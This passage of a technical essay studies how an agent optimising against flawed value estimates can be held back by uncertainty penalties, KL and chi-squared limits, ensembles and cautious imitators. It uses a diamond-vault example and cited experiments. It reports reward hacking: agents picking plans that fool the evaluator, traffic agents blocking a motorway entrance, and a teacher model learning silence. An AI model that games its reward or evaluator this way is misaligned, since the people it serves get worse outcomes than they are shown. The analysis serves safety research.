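If ê is too low at a state that the chosen plan reaches, and F overvalues that state, the bound J*(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π̂) can fail. This is the dangerous failure, because the plan's penalised return is then higher than the return the owner will get. If ê is too low along the best policy's path, and F undervalues the states there, the bound J_pen(π*) ≥ J*(π*) − 2E(π*) can fail. The agent may then miss a good plan, but the plan it chooses is still worth at least its penalised return.

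### Pricing the three plans

The table shows the penalised utilities of the three plans for several weights.

| λ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice | True utility of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 | C | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 5.95 | 7.35 | 7.75 | C | 3.0 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 2.5 | B | 7.0 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.1 | −18.5 | A | 6.1 |

With λ = 0.25 the penalty is too weak to stop plan C. With λ = 4 the agent narrowly prefers plan A to plan B, which leaves the owner 0.9 worse off. The agent switches from C to B at λ = 0.31 and from B to A at λ = 3.75, so a fairly rough value of λ would be good enough here. The designers can compute both thresholds without knowing any true utilities, but they can't compute which of the three plans is right.

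The estimates can be rough too. Plan C's actual error is 6.5, but with λ = 1 the agent chooses plan B as long as the estimate for plan C is above 2.6.

But no value of λ helps when all five maps make the same mistake about plan C. Its estimated error is then 0.1, the lowest of the three plans, so with λ = 1 it scores 9.4, well ahead of the other two. Raising λ increases its lead because the other plans are penalised more.

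### Penalising bad predictions

MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions in the real world. MOPO first learns a dynamics model, which predicts how the world changes after each action, and the agent then practises inside that model. Without a safeguard, the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by finding a movement that works only in the model.

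To see how a prediction error affects the return, imagine following the model for j steps and reality after that. Following the model for one more step changes the expected return by the discounted difference in value between the next state the model predicts and the next state that really occurs. Adding up these changes over every j gives the whole gap between imagined and real return. If u(s, a) is an upper limit on the error in the predicted probabilities after action a in state s, the agent can safely use the reward

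r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γr_max/(1 − γ)

where r_max is the largest possible reward.

This λ converts an error in probability into an error in return, and it can be very large. If rewards are between 0 and 10 and γ is 0.99, λ is 990. Getting the probability of some event wrong by one percentage point then reduces the reward by up to 9.9 at every step, which is almost the maximum reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues have no estimator that is certain to be an upper limit on the error, so they use the largest standard deviation predicted by any model in an ensemble and let the user set λ instead of using this value.

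They tested MOPO on simulated robots from D4RL, a collection of recordings for comparing offline methods. It had the highest average score of six methods on 6 of the 12 datasets. The penalty mattered most on two harder tasks that they built themselves, in which the robot had to do something different from what the recordings showed:

| Task | Best recorded run | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
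| Running, as in the recordings | – | 6,406 | 6,409 |
| Jumping, from recordings of running | 1,809 | 4,017 | −981 |
| Running at a 30° angle, from recordings of running straight | 2,312 | 2,531 | 19 |

Without the penalty, the jumping result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5,625. Even so, the penalty clearly let the robots go well beyond their data, though within limits. The average return was still 2,571 at 45°, but it fell to 841 at 60°, about the average of the recorded runs, and was negative at 90°.

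In the jumping task, Yu and colleagues also tried penalising the model's actual prediction error, which they could get from the simulator. This did no better than penalising the estimate (3,819, compared with 4,017), so a more accurate estimator wouldn't have helped much in that task.

MOPO's penalty is still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with a different training algorithm for use on real robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeats that set-up on a simulated four-legged robot, with several values of λ. Higher values brought the imagined reward closer to the reward in the simulator, but also lowered the imagined reward.

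### A dead end in the imagined world

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) was published at about the same time as MOPO but uses a threshold instead of a graded penalty. It trains four dynamics models and measures the largest disagreement between any two of them. If the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the simulation moves the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

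In the vault, a threshold of 1 on ê would send plan C to HALT and leave plans A and B with their full translated utilities, so the agent would choose B. A threshold of 0.5 would also send plan B to HALT, leaving only A. Under either threshold, plan C would go to HALT however high its translated utility. But a plan that passes briefly through a doubtful state on its way to a good one would lose everything after that point. Yu and colleagues mention avoiding this loss as a possible advantage of their graded penalty.

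The guarantee is weaker the sooner the best policy enters an unknown state. Part of the possible loss in Kidambi and colleagues' theorem is proportional to E[γᵀ], where T is the time of first entry. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.90 if the policy enters after 10 steps and about 0.007 if it enters after 500.

The value of HALT also affects whether the penalty deters the agent. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction but gives the final state a reward of zero. In general, a reward of zero deters an agent only if carrying on is worth more than zero. If every familiar plan had negative utility, the agent would head for the unfamiliar states it was supposed to avoid.

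MOReL had the best average result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. During training on four robots, the return in the pessimistic imagined world never rose far above the real return, as the theory predicts. On D4RL, MOReL averaged 64.4, compared with 36.6 for MOPO. MOPO did better on all four datasets for one robot, and MOReL did better on the other eight. The two systems also differ in their models and training algorithms, so these results don't show that thresholds are better than graded penalties.

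HALT exists only in the agent's imagination during planning. Whether a real system can safely stop halfway through a plan is a separate problem.

### From predictions to translations

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that MOPO and MOReL both take the reward function as given. They penalise uncertainty about what will happen, but a vault agent also needs a penalty for uncertainty about how good an outcome is. Its predictor might correctly forecast the position of every atom in plan C. MOPO would then apply no penalty, and plan C would score highest, at 9.5.

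The two charges can be added together. If ê limits the translation error and u limits the prediction error, the same reasoning gives a lower bound on true return for an agent that maximises

U_H(F(s_M)) − ê(s_M) − λu(s_M, a)

The translation charge needs no large conversion factor, because ê is already in units of utility.

The experimental results carry over less well than the algebra. Every recording gives a dynamics model the correct answer, because it shows what happened next, but a translation map learns from people's labels, which may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter. Ensembles may also be less informative about values than about dynamics. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 2022 work by Gleave and Irving, who trained ensembles of reward models for language. They found that the ensembles' uncertainty was only weakly related to their error, partly because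 every member started from the same language model. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that even for dynamics, bad estimates can make a penalty harmful.

### Ruling plans out

Designers can also use the estimate as a hard constraint, choosing the plan with the highest translated utility among those with ê below a limit. Duffey (2026) proposes a general system of this kind in *Admissibility Alignment*. It simulates many possible futures for each policy and discards policies that are too likely to break a rule or whose average loss in the worst cases is too large. It then compares the expected utility of the remaining policies.

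A high enough translated utility can outweigh a graded penalty, but not a constraint. Suppose F valued plan C at 20, with the same estimated error of 7.0. With λ = 1, plan C would score 13.0 and beat plan B. If 7.0 is an upper bound on the error, this is the right choice, because plan C must be worth at least 13. A constraint makes more sense when the designers trust the estimate to identify bad translations but not to measure how bad they are. They still have to decide where to set the limit, which Duffey argues is a value judgment about how many good actions to block to avoid a disaster.

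### Lava and the worst case

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a well-known example of the need for caution about values. Alice, an engineer, designs a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward assigns it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in.

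Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted, given the maps she had in mind. Each candidate for the true reward is a list of weights w on features of the terrain. They assume that Alice was more likely to write a reward w̃ if it produces behaviour on the training maps that is good according to w:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × the expected value, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

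Here β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w. Since the training maps contain no lava, a reward that punishes lava explains her choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot keeps both candidates and plans cautiously, so it drives around the lava.

In the experiments, lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot was much less likely to drive into lava when it used the method than when it followed the written reward literally. The method worked even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. However, every method did worse when the reward depended on the output of a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target before the robot evaluated it.

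That classifier does the same job as F, which suggests applying the caution to F's translations. Once F has translated plan C as "exceptionally secure diamond", uncertainty about U_H doesn't help, because every plausible version of the owner's values approves of secure diamonds. The agent needs to consider different utilities for the machine state itself, and therefore different translations of it.

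A vault agent could do this by scoring each plan by the lowest value any of its maps gives that plan. Plans B and C then score 7.1 and 4.8, so plan B beats plan C without any λ. If the maps give plan A values of 5.9, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.1, which matches its estimated error of 0.2, it scores 5.9. With the shared mistake, plan C's lowest value is 9.4 and it wins again. Inverse reward design avoids this by considering every reward in its set that fits the training behaviour, rather than a handful that training happened to produce. The drawback is that almost anything new might be terrible, so the robot would also avoid new things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

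### Staying close to a trusted policy

The penalties so far depend on the states a plan leads to. Designers can instead charge the agent for acting differently from a reference policy they trust. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In situation s, it is

D_KL(π‖π_ref)[s] = E_{a∼π}[log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))]

This averages, over the actions that the new policy takes, the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to take each action than the reference policy is. It is 0 if the policies are identical. If the new policy always takes an action that the reference takes one time in 1,000, it is log(1,000), or about 6.9.

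*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) introduced a method that limits the KL divergence between an agent's policies before and after each update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines the trust region as the set of policies within that limit. The limit keeps each update small enough for estimates made with the old policy to remain useful. But it is always measured from the latest policy, so many small updates can still take the agent far from its original policy.

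In language-model training, the reference normally stays fixed. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the standard objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where y is a response and r(y) its reward. To apply this to the vault, suppose that a reference policy picks plan A 90% of the time, plan B 9.9% and plan C 0.1%. With translated utility as the reward, the new policy would choose as follows:

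| β | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 96.7% | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 49.9% | 27.5% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 65.4% | 32.2% | 2.4% | 6.3 |
| 4 | 86.0% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 6.2 |

None of these reaches the 7.0 that the owner gets from always choosing plan B. The KL penalty is larger for actions the reference policy would rarely take, so it also discourages plan B. A plan that safely puts the diamond on a new shelf would get the same penalty as plan C if the reference policy chose it equally rarely.

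Keeping a policy close to a reference also doesn't guarantee that it will reach familiar states. TRPO, as *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) sets it out, limits the divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states that the old policy visits and the actions it takes there. Suppose that the new policy differs from the old one in only one of every 1,000 such states. In that state, 99% of the time, it takes an action that the old policy took 0.1% of the time, and it scales down the probabilities of all the other actions in proportion. The average divergence is only about 0.005, but that one action might start plan C. A new way of locking the doors, on the other hand, could involve very different actions and still end with the diamond on its pedestal. If the estimate is good, a penalty on estimated error would allow the new locking method and discourage the step into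 plan C.

Designers can compute the KL penalty exactly from the two policies, without having to estimate anyone's utility. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines the penalty with caution about values by taking the lowest reward from an ensemble and subtracting a KL penalty. But KL penalties can also fail when an agent optimises hard against a flawed reward.

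### Setting λ without seeing true utility

Setting λ to 1 has a clear meaning only if ê is an upper bound on the error and is in the same units as utility. If ê is a distance between activations, λ has no natural value. Even with the right units, λ has to correct for estimates that are consistently too low or too high.

The designers can set λ using the labelled scenes held back from training. They compute e/ê, the ratio of actual to estimated error, for each scene and choose a λ at least as large as most of the ratios. With 99 scenes, they could take the 95th smallest ratio. If it is 1.3, then λ = 1.3 makes the penalty at least as large as the actual error for 95% of new scenes from the same distribution. This is a form of conformal prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a related procedure to calibrate a reward model's uncertainty on held-out data. But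 if no held-out scene resembles plan C, these ratios put no limit on the ratio for plan C, which is 65 with the shared mistake.

Hahami and colleagues derive a weight from the KL penalty instead of tuning it. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward look worse, but pays more the further it moves from the designers' beliefs. The resulting score is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is the ensemble's mean reward when β is very large, and the lowest reward in the ensemble when β is close to 0. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), so the weight on the variance is 1/(2β).

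The five maps' values for plan C have a variance of about 12.2. With β = 1, the normal formula gives plan C a score of 3.4 and plan B a score of 7.5, so B wins. With β = 10, plan C scores 8.9 and wins. The formula replaces one difficult choice with another, since designers pick β to control how far the policy may move. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and that they use the same β for simplicity. The normal approximation can also be too pessimistic. At β = 1, it gives plan C a score below the lowest of the five maps' values, 4.8, while the exact formula gives 6.4. With only five maps, the estimated variance also has a typical error of about 71%.

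The remaining option is to try several weights and see what happens. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this with a language model that answered school mathematics problems. It wrote 512 answers to each problem and a reward model picked the best. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and used its prediction error as the penalty. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct:

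| Penalty's share of the score | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% |
| 1 (reward model ignored) | 79.8% |

The penalty clearly helped, but most of the gain remained without the reward model. Choosing the most typical answer worked well on these problems, so the result is weaker evidence that the penalty identified errors in the reward.

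The best weight also changed with the task. On a harder and quite different set of reasoning problems, the penalty alone reached 22.1%, the combination 11.0% and the reward model alone 1.7%. The small network had trained only on the school problems. A weight that suits familiar cases may be much too low for unfamiliar ones, where the reward is less reliable. Yu, Wu and Block could see this because every problem had a known answer, but the vault's designers have no known answers for states like plan C.

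### Charging for doubt about value

A penalty on unfamiliarity would discourage good new ideas along with bad ones. A participant in an online discussion argues that an agent should instead estimate its uncertainty about a plan's value and subtract several standard deviations from the estimated value, with five as a rule of thumb. An unfamiliar plan would then receive only a small penalty if the agent were confident of its value. The agent would also have a reason to safely investigate plans it was unsure about, since learning more would shrink the penalty.

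In the vault, the standard deviation across the five maps is 0.1 for plan A, 0.29 for plan B and 3.5 for plan C. Subtracting five standard deviations gives scores of 5.5, 6.0 and −7.9, so plan B scores highest. Because ê is twice the standard deviation, this is the same as setting λ to 2.5. A diamond on a new shelf would also score well if the maps agreed about it.

This is a good argument for basing the penalty on value, as ê does. The participant also calls the underlying problem solved, because statisticians have known for decades how to correct for choosing the option with the highest estimate. But those corrections depend on a reasonable account of what the agent doesn't know. When all five maps share the mistake about plan C, their standard deviation is 0.07, so subtracting five standard deviations still leaves plan C with a score of about 9.1.

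### When caution prevents learning

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether a penalty is needed. They describe a choice between two slot machines. The recordings cover only one, which pays out half the time, and an ensemble is about ten times more uncertain about the other. With a large enough λ, the agent plays the familiar machine forever, even if the other pays out every time. An agent without a penalty tries the unknown machine a few times and then stays with the better one, so it loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

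Their full method trains an agent in many plausible versions of the world, so the agent learns to adapt to whichever one it is in. It still uses uncertainty, but only to end an imagined run once the model becomes unreliable. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it beat the previous best results on seven. It did best when the recordings were of poor quality, which is when staying close to them does the most harm.

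This is a serious objection to penalties in settings where mistakes do little harm and the agent can observe the results. A slot machine, for example, shows its payout after each play. But after carrying out plan C, the vault agent would observe only the translated utility, which would still be 9.5, so the plan would seem good unless somebody independently worked out what had happened to the diamond.

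## What happens when the agent optimises against the estimate

The guarantee for penalised utility holds only if the estimated error is high enough for the plan the agent chooses, and the agent's search makes this less likely. Plans score highest when F overrates them and their estimated error is too low, so a search for high scores tends to find such plans.

### A fourth plan

Suppose the agent finds plan D, which ends in another state with no human counterpart. F translates that state as an extremely secure diamond, but this time the estimated error is low.

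| Plan | Translated utility | Estimated error | Score at λ = 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| B | 7.5 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| C | 9.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| D | 9.8 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 1.0 |

The agent picks plan D, and the owner gets 1.0 instead of 7.0. As with the shared mistake about plan C, no value of λ makes the agent choose plan B. Plan A would score higher than plan D if λ exceeded 38, but the agent would then reject almost anything new.

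Such a defect can be rare and still decide the outcome. If one plan in 10,000 has it, an agent that considers 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. With 10,000 plans the chance is about 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. F and ê are equally accurate in all three cases, so a more thorough search is enough to make them unsafe. The designers would probably not notice the defect in advance, since a test on 1,000 random plans would miss it about 90% of the time.

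For the same reason, an estimate that is high enough for 95% of plans doesn't justify 95% confidence in the plan the agent picks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that a language model's reward model must be reliable in the regions that optimisation leads to, as well as predict existing labels well.

Ordinary noise is much less harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what to expect when a score equals true utility plus independent, normally distributed noise. If true utility is also normal, with mean m, and the noise averages zero, a plan with score x has an expected true utility of

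m + (x − m) × Var(utility) / (Var(utility) + Var(noise))

If the mean is 5 and both variances are 1, a plan that scores 9 is worth only 7 on average, but plans with higher scores are still better on average. More optimisation does harm only if the errors are of another kind, such as plan D's, which are largest among the plans with the best scores.

### How over-optimisation develops

Nobody appears to have measured this effect for a translation map, but Gao and colleagues measured it for reward models. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model's responses against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

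They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and found that the gold score R followed

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

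Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how quickly they turn into losses. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting point at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

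Larger proxies had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. The policy with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise more than the one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about more capable agents, but it covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their trends might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

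They attribute the decline mainly to responses leaving the proxy's training distribution. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, so the problem persists even without a separate reward model.

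A vault's designers would see only the proxy score, which keeps rising after true utility starts to fall. They would want to know how much search is safe with a given number of labelled scenes. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they identified no explicit law for this effect. Gao and colleagues also estimated that, if α and β stay constant, splitting the reinforcement learning into k equal rounds, each with a newly trained proxy, adds βd log k to the final gold score.

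### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether penalising disagreement between proxies would help. They used a similar design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but also randomly reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. They trained five proxies from different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

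With best-of-n, neither of the two cautious rules led to over-optimisation with up to 12,500 responses, but the mean did when there were wrong labels. With wrong labels, the final gold score was up to about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single proxy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

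The wrong labels in this experiment were random, however, whereas a convincing fake would mislead everyone in the same way.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used real human preferences for two of three tasks and found more serious limits. They trained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out examples. But when two reward models built on different language models scored the same 16 new responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time.

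On a summarisation task, the chosen summaries beat the original model's 90% of the time when the ensemble's members came from different language models, 87.3% when the members shared one language model, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The vault's designers could introduce this kind of diversity by varying how they train the network underneath F, as well as the last stage of training.

But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five bad habits that the ensembles didn't prevent, because all the members rewarded them:

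- Assistants presented about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length.
- Summaries copied much longer sequences from the original text.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became very short.
- Those summaries also left out numbers.

Each habit exaggerated a feature the reward models had learned to associate with quality. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Plan D could arise in the same way. If every map has learned to associate less movement with a safer diamond, they may all give a very high value to a strange state in which nothing moves.

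Ensembles that need less compute may be even more vulnerable. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three small output layers to one reward model and found that this worked about as well as three separate models. But the three output layers share almost the entire network, so a mistake in its internal features would presumably affect all three.

### Warnings from inside the reward model

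*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that responses which exploit the reward model tend to be outliers among the reward model's internal representations. It uses Mahalanobis distance to detect and penalise these responses.

It also gives a reason why distance might limit error. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of internal features h, and the learned weights are off by Δ. The reward is then off by Δᵀh. If Σ is the covariance of the features on familiar responses, and the errors there have a variance of at most B, then

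|Δᵀh| ≤ √B × √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

where h is measured from the average familiar response. The second square root is the Mahalanobis distance. If the errors on familiar responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, a response at a distance of 15 can be misjudged by at most 3, relative to the average familiar response.

This link between unfamiliarity and error is useful, but it assumes that the right reward is a weighted sum of the features the model already has. If a real diamond and a fake have the same values for those features, they also have the same distance, and the bound fails for one of them. For plan D, an estimated error of 0.3 would correspond to a distance of only 1.5, which is quite ordinary.

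*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related index that uses extreme outliers in the reward model's representations as an early sign of over-optimisation. Standard training of a language model compares several responses to one prompt and treats their rewards as equally reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* instead gives uncertain rewards less weight, so the model learns less from them. It reports less exploitation of the reward model on three preference datasets. In the vault, the agent would learn little about plan C if its reward had a low weight, whereas a penalty would teach the agent to avoid it.

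The selection effect applies to each of these signals too once it becomes part of the score. If the agent is penalised for outliers, its search will favour overrated plans that look typical. It therefore makes sense to keep at least one error estimate out of the agent's objective and use it only to flag unfamiliar states.

Such an estimate should also be trained on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained models with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, and with a general language model that hadn't seen that data. The language model revealed more over-optimisation.

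### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty needs no error estimate, so it may protect the owner from plan D even when ê doesn't. Suppose that the reference policy picks plan A 89.99% of the time, plan B 9.9%, plan C 0.1% and plan D 0.01%. If the agent maximises penalised utility, with λ = 1, minus β times the KL divergence, it makes these choices:

| β | Plan A | Plan B | Plan D | Expected true utility |
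|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 2.9% | 96.8% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 46.0% | 45.7% | 8.4% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 74.9% | 24.8% | 0.3% | 6.3 |

With β = 1 the agent almost never picks plan D, because the reference policy almost never does. The two penalties complement each other here, since the error penalty removes plan C.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although they thought this might depend on their settings. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true utility plus an error, and find that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. This means that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

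If the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can provably reach any average score while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as desired. Such a policy almost always copies the reference policy, but very occasionally does something whose score is far too high. This makes the average score very high, though the true utility may be no higher than the reference policy's.

To see why, suppose the new policy produces an error of at least t with probability 10/t. This raises the average score by roughly 10 or more, whatever t is. The KL divergence depends on how likely such an error was under the reference policy:

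| Size of error, t | Probability under the new policy | KL if the reference probability is 1/t³ | KL if it is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, in the third column, larger errors make the deception cheaper. In the light-tailed case, the cost stays near 10.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if true utility has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

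They looked for heavy tails in two public reward models by scoring 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, so this failure probably doesn't explain the over-optimisation that others have measured. The vault's designers could also prevent it by capping translated utility at 10, since a bounded score can't have a heavy tail. But the cap wouldn't affect plan D, which has a translated utility of 9.8.

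### Charging for unusual outcomes

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes two changes to the KL penalty. The first is to compare the states that two policies visit as well as the actions they take. In a simulation of diabetes care, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Their second change is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence

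χ² = E_π[ μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) − 1 ]

where μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. If a policy always ends up somewhere that the reference policy reaches with probability p, its KL divergence is log(1/p) and its χ² is 1/p − 1. For always picking plan D, these are 9.2 and 9,999. Chi-squared also deals with the heavy-tailed example. As the KL divergence in the third column falls from 1.06 to 0.0003, χ² rises from about 10,000 to about 100 million.

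Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on true improvement. Let r be the correlation between the score and true utility under the reference policy. Let G be the policy's gain in score over the reference, and G* its gain in true utility, each divided by the corresponding standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

G* ≥ (1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²)χ²))

For the vault's four plans, with translated utility as the score, r is 0.80. Always picking plan B gives G = 2.9 and χ² = 9.1, so the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 1.4 standard deviations, or 0.40 units of utility. The actual improvement is 0.81 units. The bound is negative for policies that always pick one of the other plans. The rule therefore selects plan B without any estimate of the error at individual states.

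The weak point is r, which depends on true utilities. If the designers estimate it from 100 plans drawn from the reference policy, there is about a 90% chance that the sample contains only plans A and B. On those two plans, higher scores always go with higher true utility, so the estimated correlation is 1. This removes the χ² term and with it the penalty, so the agent is free to choose plan D. Mislabelled scenes can also inflate r. The theorem covers only policies that visit only states the reference policy also visits, and it doesn't guarantee that any policy can improve on the reference.

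Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings where optimising the score alone did great harm. In the traffic simulation, the score was average speed, and the trained cars blocked a motorway entrance so that traffic on the motorway could move faster. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better:

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
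|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The largest improvement over the usual KL penalty is in glucose control, and most of it comes from comparing visited states as well as actions. KL divergence on states and actions scored −48.9 there, almost as good as chi-squared. Comparing states makes no difference for the language model, because each response is a single decision. Each result uses the best penalty weight for that case, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward.

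### An imitator that can't rule things out

Both penalties need a reference policy that rarely does anything terrible. In practice, the reference is often a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a model may be a poor substitute for the people it imitates.

In a new situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it has too little data to exclude them. The agent can exploit that probability. In the vault, suppose the owner would never choose plan D, but the imitator gives it 1% probability instead of 0.01%. With β = 1, the agent now picks plan D about 25% of the time.

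Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter ones more weight. Each hypothesis has a twin that predicts the same behaviour until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's goal. Past data can't distinguish a hypothesis from its twin, because the event has never happened. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the twins keep about a millionth of the total probability. After the event, the agent can therefore pursue its goal almost perfectly with a total KL divergence, over its whole lifetime, of about 20 bits, or 14 nats (the same quantity measured with natural logarithms).

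More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Experiments with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, tested for a similar effect. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Its total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 nats in one experiment and 20 in another. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and once the silence had begun, continuing it added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time.

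A limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. Another language model rated the original teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons. The experiment supports the claim that imitators allow simple, unhuman behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test the claim that the best strategies for getting reward are usually simple.

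The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. If one of those hypotheses is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person, and it rules out any action the person would never take. Suppose five such hypotheses give plan D probabilities of 3%, 1%, 1%, 0% and 0%. An imitator that averaged them would give plan D 1%, but this one gives it 0%, so the agent can't choose it.

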